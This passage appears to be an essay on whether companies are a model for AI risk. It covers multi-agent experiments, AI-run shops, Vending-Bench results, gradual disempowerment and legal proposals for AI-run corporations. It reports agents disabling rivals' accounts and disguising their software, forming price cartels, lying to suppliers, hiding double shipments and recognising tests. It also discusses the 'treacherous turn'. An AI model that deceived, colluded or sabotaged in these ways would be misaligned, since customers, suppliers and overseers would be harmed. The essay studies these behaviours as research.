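The law deals with this in companies mainly through punishment. Grace observes that even very bad people behave tolerably most of the time because it is in their interest, and that incentives could make some badly aligned AIs behave too. She thinks incentives probably work less well on more capable agents. An agent that can hide what it has done, or resist punishment, has less to fear. Economic models of hired agents offer limited guidance, because in most of them the agent gains extra pay or an easier life while still working on the task. The worst fear about AI is that a system will abandon the task and keep the power it gained from it.

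Chiang found it ironic that people hoped to make AI "friendly" when society had failed to teach companies any ethics. He meant this as a criticism of companies, but it is also a reason to worry about AI. Companies are only partly aligned with the public good, even after centuries of lawmaking and even though people with consciences run them. AI developers have one advantage over company regulators, which is that they can copy a system, test it in thousands of situations and retrain it. Nobody can rerun 2018 to see how Facebook would have behaved with a different metric.

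### Does one fear crowd out the other?

Companies and AI may both be dangerous, but people have limited attention. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that urged readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". People who make this complaint often suspect that talk of doomsday is a distraction that suits technology companies.

Swoboda and colleagues examine four ways in which talk of existential risk is said to distract from the present harms of AI: it increases investment in AI, lets executives dominate the debate, allows companies to steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to regulate systems that do not exist yet. They ask whether each effect is real, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harms. They find little support for the complaint. The success of ChatGPT is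 a simpler explanation for the rise in investment. Executives also dominated debates about tobacco and energy, usually by playing down the risks. In 2024 the governor of California signed laws on deepfakes but vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models.

They accept that some trade-offs exist. For example, removing bias from training data may reduce present harms but do little about existential risk. Their examples show that politicians have not ignored present harms, but not how much more politicians would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2023 for a six-month pause in AI development, so he has a stake in the question.

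Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the complaint in three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated what harm AI could cause and, in the later experiments, how likely the harm was and how much it would matter.

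The headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. The table shows their effect on ratings of those harms, relative to the control group.

| Ratings of present harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
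| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| How likely they are (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| How much they would matter (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the fall of 0.42 supports the complaint. It narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing several hypotheses, and it did not recur in the third and largest experiment. Participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophes, and thought present harms were more likely.

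The experiments are good evidence that a few frightening headlines do not make people stop caring about bias or job losses. They are much weaker evidence about the effects of years of news coverage, or about the people who decide what to fund and regulate. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI overlook documented harms. The experiments also did not test whether calling companies "the real AI" makes people take the risk from machines less seriously.

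Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not led to lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They say concern about AI rises when messages deal with nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to relationships or mental health.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the view of AI as a potential superintelligence that people would have to contain. They compare it with electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people and institutions remained in control. Organisations need time to change how they work, which slows the spread of even very capable AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt the paperclip story, because a company would try a system on small jobs before letting it run anything important, and a system that took its orders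 absurdly literally would fail at those jobs.

That kind of trial would catch a clumsy system, but it might miss one that behaved well only while people were watching. Organisations may still adopt AI slowly even as it improves rapidly, but the systems they eventually adopt may then be much more capable than the ones they first tried.

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that fear of companies and fear of AI can lead to conflicting policies. A government afraid that somebody will build or misuse a dangerous AI may want to restrict the most powerful systems to a few companies it can supervise. Narayanan and Kapoor object that this would concentrate power in those companies and leave everyone else more vulnerable if the restrictions failed. They would rather spread AI widely and strengthen society's defences. A voter who is equally worried about companies and machines still has to choose between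 these policies.

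## What changes when AI systems do a company's work?

Companies have stayed controllable partly because they consist of people, who think at human speed, cannot be copied and sometimes refuse orders. A company could replace many of its staff with AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. By late 2026, teams of agents had finished projects that people expected to take years, and single agents had run small shops. These cases provide some evidence about which of these limits weaken.

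### Thirteen million lines in eleven days

The best evidence about speed comes from mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem is the statement that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Mathematicians have since worked on rewriting it so that a computer can check every step, which means spelling out everything a human reader would fill in. In 2024, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London started a community project to do this, which people expected to take years.

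In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a complete version. In 11 days, dozens of agents built on its model, Claude, had written 13 million lines of Lean, a programming language for proofs, and proved about 29,500 intermediate theorems.

In several early attempts, the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The researcher in charge, Tianyi Peng, then moved the work to Prove2Me, a platform he had designed with colleagues at Columbia University. It keeps a graph that links each theorem to the smaller statements it depends on. Any agent can split a hard statement into parts, and the others can look up which unproved parts are ready to work on. In a human team, the number of pairs who might need to talk grows much faster than the number of people, but agents that can consult the graph do not all need to talk to each other.

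The following month, the company Axiom Math finished an even longer proof, that of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. About a hundred mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how its staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce 43.1 million lines of Lean. The work exposed errors in the published articles. Most were minor, but 34 departures from the published proof needed real attention. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which Cureton, Ilin and colleagues had to prove differently in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

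In November Anthropic repeated the Fermat project with 1,000 agents, one leader and 999 helpers. They had no Prove2Me and no researcher to steer them, only general tools and a shared database where they claimed tasks and left notes. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that they finished in 28.7 hours with a proof one-seventh as long. That is about nine times as fast, but the two runs are not directly comparable because the second team used a newer model and started with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 smaller results that the first team had already proved.

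Arbital's point that speed does not parallelise still holds, because extra agents help only with work that can be divided among them. But AI can also shorten the work that can't be divided. AI workers that think ten times as fast as people could do ten days of consecutive steps in one day.

### Whose plan was it?

These projects don't show how good such teams are at strategy, because people supplied much of the plan. The first Fermat team followed a simplified version of Wiles's proof that three mathematicians had already written up. Peng's occasional instructions were about priorities, such as "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon". Axiom gave its agents an initial blueprint. In the November run, the list of 60 statements supplied part of the plan by marking the milestones between the start and the theorem.

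The agents could also check their work with Lean, which accepts correct proofs and rejects incorrect ones, so nobody had to recognise a good idea by looking at it. Miles argued that a company's strategy can be no better than its managers' ability to tell good ideas from bad ones. That limit disappears where a machine can check the answer, but it remains for decisions such as a merger, where a board has no equivalent of Lean.

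Buzzard has a five-year grant to do what the agents did. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports his view that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, since mathematicians already knew that the theorem was true. He was nevertheless impressed by what it shows about computer-checked proofs, and told Anthropic that it was an "extraordinary" achievement. AI can do more than follow a human outline. Anthropic contrasts the Fermat project with recent AI work on the Riemann hypothesis, which produced new mathematics. But machines can check new proofs too, so even these proofs are little evidence of how agents would handle decisions that nobody can check in advance.

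### Hiring a thousand copies

A company that uses AI agents can start a thousand copies of one that already knows the job, as long as it can pay for the computing, instead of having to find, recruit and train a thousand engineers. According to Arbital, companies could not redesign the minds they depend on. With AI staff, the developer can retrain those minds, and a company that rents them can at least rewrite their instructions or switch them all to a better model at once.

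The drawback is that copies think alike. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of a shared program the same name. In a writing workshop, several agents given no guidance on subject called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When agents shared a computer system with limited capacity for jobs, they all tried to get in first by repeating their requests up to 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and had 117 jobs accepted.

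Miles's model of a company that picks the best of many ideas can be used to estimate how much is lost when copies of an AI system have similar ideas. Suppose the quality of the copies' ideas has a correlation of 0.9, a figure chosen only for illustration. The best of a hundred ideas would then score about 116, and the best of a thousand about 120, even if the chooser always recognised it. The best idea from three people thinking independently would score about 117. A company could reduce the problem by mixing models from different developers and giving agents different information. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more than those in its experiments, though still less than people would.

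### Do groups of agents do worse than single ones?

What changes depends on how much the AI agents rely on each other. In one of Anthropic's experiments, a team of 45 agents shared a forum and looked for security flaws in 15 pieces of open-source software. The team found 266, compared with 21 for agents that worked separately on assigned sections. But it used about four times as much computing, and about half of the flaws it found were in sections the separate agents had not been assigned. In the sections both searched, the two methods used about the same amount of computing per flaw. The team did specialise and build its own tools, which the separate agents had no occasion to do.

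Groups struggled more when they had to build one thing together. Teams of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to write an online text-based fantasy game. All the games were bad. Agents running on the older models kept making changes that clashed with each other's work and then abandoning them. With two newer models, agents mostly avoided clashes by sticking to their own files. Only agents running on Sonnet 5 both shared files and got most of their changes accepted. Putting one agent in charge as chief executive made little difference.

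Another test measured whether groups could combine what their members knew. For example, four agents might have to choose between two job candidates. The facts they share favour the first, but each agent also has a fact the others lack, and together these facts show that the second is better. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. With most models, groups did so in only 17% to 36% of cases, below the 50% expected from tossing a coin. They settled on the answer that the shared facts supported and gave too little weight to the rest. Human groups make the same mistake. Groups of Mythos 5, the best performer, got about 85% right, so better models may reduce the problem, but even they did worse than a single agent with all the facts.

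Some bad behaviour arose only because there was more than one agent. Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, and did not tell them about each other. They soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and disguised their own software as somebody else's. Most runs with the two oldest models ended by force or not at all, while 98% of those with Mythos 5 ended in a truce, in some cases after one agent had locked out the others. Departments in human companies also have conflicting goals, but they don't usually disable each other's systems.

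Cooperation can be harmful too. In a pricing game, three to eight agents sold the same product, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they could send private messages, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they could not, they matched each other's prices to the penny on a public list. Customers would consider this a failure, but any company that uses such agents would consider it a success.

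All of these experiments used Anthropic's own models in situations its researchers designed, often to provoke trouble. They show that such failures can happen even when a model behaves well on its own, but they don't show how common the failures are in real companies.

### A shop in the lunchroom

Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, also put a version of Claude called Claudius in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the first version of Claudius lost money, let employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a heavy loss, and once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

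For the second phase, Claudius got newer models, a system for tracking customers, better web search and a display of what each item had cost. The business rarely had a losing week after that, and it expanded to New York and London. One of the most useful changes was a rule requiring Claudius to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. It then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but both were more realistic. Anthropic concluded that "bureaucracy matters", much as the consultants had found in the textile plants near Mumbai.

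Anthropic also created a second agent, Seymour Cash, to act as chief executive, setting targets and approving financial decisions, but it was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. Some nights Cash and Claudius sent each other messages about "eternal transcendence". They ran on the same model and had many of the same blind spots. An agent with a job of its own, designing T-shirts and other merchandise, worked out better.

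Claudius and Cash also made mistakes that most shopkeepers would not. They were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, which a 1958 American law forbids. Claudius tried to hire a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. During a vote on the chief executive's name, an employee convinced Claudius, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted one way. Claudius then announced that a staff member called Mihir had been elected the real chief executive. People had to undo this, and also had to deliver the goods and fill the shelves.

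Anthropic suspects that many of these problems came from training the models to be helpful, which led them to run the shop like a friend who wants to be nice. The single-minded company that Chiang described would behave in almost the opposite way.

### Better profits, worse manners

Newer models are less nice than older ones. *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulation by Andon Labs, tests whether a model can manage a business sensibly for a long time. The model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year, and its score is its bank balance at the end. It has to find suppliers, negotiate by email, set prices and deal with complaints. In another version, several models run competing machines in the same place.

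Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives the September 2026 results for models from OpenAI (GPT), Anthropic (Claude) and xAI (Grok).

| Model | Average balance after a year | Conduct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six competitive games |
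| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected cartels |

An earlier Grok model ended its year with $35. Progress is not steady, since Opus 5.5 made less than Opus 5, but the best models now turn a small stake into a reasonable sum. A simulated year with GPT-6 Sol cost only $104 in fees.

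Some of the lies took planning. Opus 5.5 once reduced the prices it had paid a supplier by about 21% and told a new supplier that it had been charged these lower prices "for months", though it had bought from the previous supplier for about three weeks. Grok 4.7 received some shipments twice and wrote itself a note making it a policy to hide this. But the most profitable model in the table did not lie, so lying was not necessary for success.

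Simulated suppliers and customers are imperfect substitutes for real ones, and a model may notice that they are simulated. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, describes Claude Fable 5.2's attempt at Vending-Bench in November. The model recognized the test and remembered details from the paper about it. It suspected a trap when a supplier went out of business, and it treated customers' complaints as exam questions. It was partly right, because the test does include dishonest and failing suppliers. But it placed only small orders, so it missed wholesale prices, and it came twelfth. A low score can therefore reflect a model's suspicion as well as its ability to run a business.

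Andon Labs now also tests models on real businesses with *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which AI systems come up with their own business ideas and compete to make the most profit. By early December 2026, fifteen of the resulting companies had made 12 sales between them, and all fifteen were losing money, with losses ranging from $18 for Exhibit Volume to $503 for Same Day Funeral Programs. These results show how much harder it is to find customers than to prove a theorem when someone has already listed the steps. The ideas may still succeed, since most new businesses that people start also lose money at first.

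### Staff who may not refuse

Employees restrain companies because they can say no, which AI agents can also do. Andon Labs found that Opus 5.5 considered joining a price cartel about thirty times and decided against it each time. Its predecessor had joined or proposed one in every game. The difference presumably came from how the developer built and trained the newer model, and a company that wanted a cartel could have kept using the older one.

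Replacing employees with copies of one AI model changes how likely a company is to meet refusal. Suppose a plan needs the cooperation of a hundred employees, and each has an independent 2% chance of refusing or reporting it. The chance that at least one will is about 87%. If the employees are instead copies of a model with the same 2% chance, and all respond in the same way, the chance stays at 2%. But copies of a model that reliably refuses to break the law could give a company a hundred honest employees at once. The variety of people in human companies provides some protection, whoever the managers are, while companies with AI staff would depend much more on what a few developers had put into their models.

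### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends this worry to all of society. It argues that people could permanently lose control of their future even if no AI seizes power and no one intends it.

The argument starts from why companies, governments and cultures have served people as well as they have. One reason is that people can influence them directly, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy. Another is that these institutions have needed people. A company needs workers and customers, and a government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so both have had reasons to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. A government that ignores its citizens may face a strike, and soldiers may refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

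AI could gradually remove the need that companies and governments have for people. If agents do a job more cheaply, a company has a reason to use them, and its competitors then have to follow. As wages shrink, people have less influence as customers. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies loses less when its citizens strike or leave. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that rely on oil revenue and depend less on their people's taxes. Changes in one area also reinforce those in another, since companies with more money can buy more political influence, and AI-made media can affect what voters want. Each step may look sensible to whoever takes it, but by the time people want to reverse the changes, they may no longer be able to.

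The law could change in the same way. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes a start-up whose human founder uses AI agents for market research, product design and pitches to investors. Such agents are subject to the law in practice, because what they do either complies with it or breaks it. They may also come to use the law, by signing contracts or going to court. Kolt adds that AI could help write, interpret and enforce laws, including those that govern AI. People could then still vote but have little part in turning their votes into rules. Kolt hopes that humans and AI will reshape the law together while preserving human control.

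Grace suggests that companies may be safe because they consist of people who can rein them in. Kulveit and colleagues describe what might happen if AI systems replaced those people.

One reply is that institutions often serve people they do not need. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments in rich democracies spend a lot on them, because pensioners vote and the law protects their savings. Norway has lived partly off oil for half a century and is still a democracy, probably because it had strong institutions before it found oil. On this view, people could keep control by owning the AI companies and taxing their profits, even if nobody had a job. AI might also strengthen their position, for example by giving every citizen the equivalent of a good lawyer.

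The reply shows that losing economic importance need not mean losing power, but it is less reassuring about a society in which almost nobody is needed. Pensioners depend on human judges, officials and police officers who expect to grow old themselves. Norway needs its people to run nearly everything except the oil fields. Votes and property rights matter only as long as somebody enforces them, and no country has yet tried using AI for most of that enforcement. The main dispute is over how much we can learn about such a society from the history of rich democracies.

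### A company with no human staff

If AI agents run businesses, the law needs a way to hold someone responsible for them. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a story set in 2030. You let Claude improve your slow internet connection. It makes seventeen copies of itself, which consult agents from other companies, and three months later the FBI tells you that your home has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, nobody claims the one that approved the connection, and it isn't clear how many were involved.

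Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity that the law has to establish. "Thin" identity connects each action to a human who may be responsible for it. "Thick" identity separates one AI agent from another, so that the law can penalize the one that did wrong. They think liability for humans will often be too weak by itself, because agents sometimes pursue their goals in ways that no human knows about. If an agent expects a penalty that sets back its own goals, it has a reason to behave.

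They propose a new kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp. Like an ordinary company, it could own property, sign contracts and appear in court. Humans would own it, but AI would run it. Delaware law does not allow this because directors must be natural persons. Every official act would carry a digital certificate unique to the A-corp. The owner would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could pass on limited permissions to other agents, such as spending up to a certain sum. An act without the certificate would not count as the A-corp's. This is a computerised version of French's internal decision structure, in which rules settle which acts by individuals are acts of the company.

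The certificate provides thin identity, since it leads back to a human owner. Thick identity is supposed to develop over time. An agent needs money and computing power to pursue any goal, and the A-corp holds both. The A-corp's manager has a reason to share control only with agents that have the same goals, and to check on them regularly. A-corps with careless managers would lose their resources and fail. Arbel and colleagues expect the survivors to act like single agents with coherent goals and respond to fines and lawsuits.

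This may take a long time. Competition did not quickly remove badly run textile firms in India, and today's AI managers can be careless with authority. Claudius, for example, accepted a made-up vote and gave the chief executive's job to the wrong person. In an A-corp, a similar mistake could give the wrong person the certificate, and with it the bank account.

Arbel and colleagues consider three objections. One is that the proposal treats AI too much like a person, but they base their case on whether incentives would work, not on whether AI is conscious. Another is the "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and misbehaves once it is strong enough to get away with it. This is a serious problem for any scheme based on penalties, because a fine deters an agent only while courts can collect it.

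The remaining objection is that A-corps could lead to rule by a small group of AIs and to gradual disempowerment. Human ownership offers some protection, since the profits would belong to people. But shareholders in ordinary companies often have little control over managers, even though both are human and think at the same speed. The owner of an A-corp might receive dividends without being able to follow or direct the business.

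Chesterman is more sceptical of the comparison with companies. A court can trace a company's decisions to people, but an AI system's decisions may be opaque even to its makers. He fears that people would use legal personality for AI to avoid liability. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could say that the car should pay for an accident, even if the car owned nothing to pay with. Ordinary companies already cause this problem, and courts sometimes ignore the separation between a company and its owners when the owners have used the company for fraud.

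The A-corp addresses part of this, because it has a named owner and can hold property that a court could seize. An owner could still give it very little money and let it take large risks, unless the law required it to hold enough to cover the damage it might do. Chesterman recommends that kind of financial security, along with traceable code and strict duties of oversight. He also thinks the law can work without new legal persons for now. Programs already make trades and negotiate contracts for people, and when a program makes a mistake, the law holds the person using it responsible, as it would hold a writer responsible for a slip of the pen. He is open to company structures designed for AI, provided any limits on liability are transparent and follow the rules for other companies.

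The comparison with a pen works well for a program that places one order, but less well for an agent that runs a business for a year and invents prices to mislead a supplier. Holding the owner fully responsible would give her a strong reason to supervise the agent, but she could do so only if she understood what it was doing, which would become harder as she handed over more of the work.
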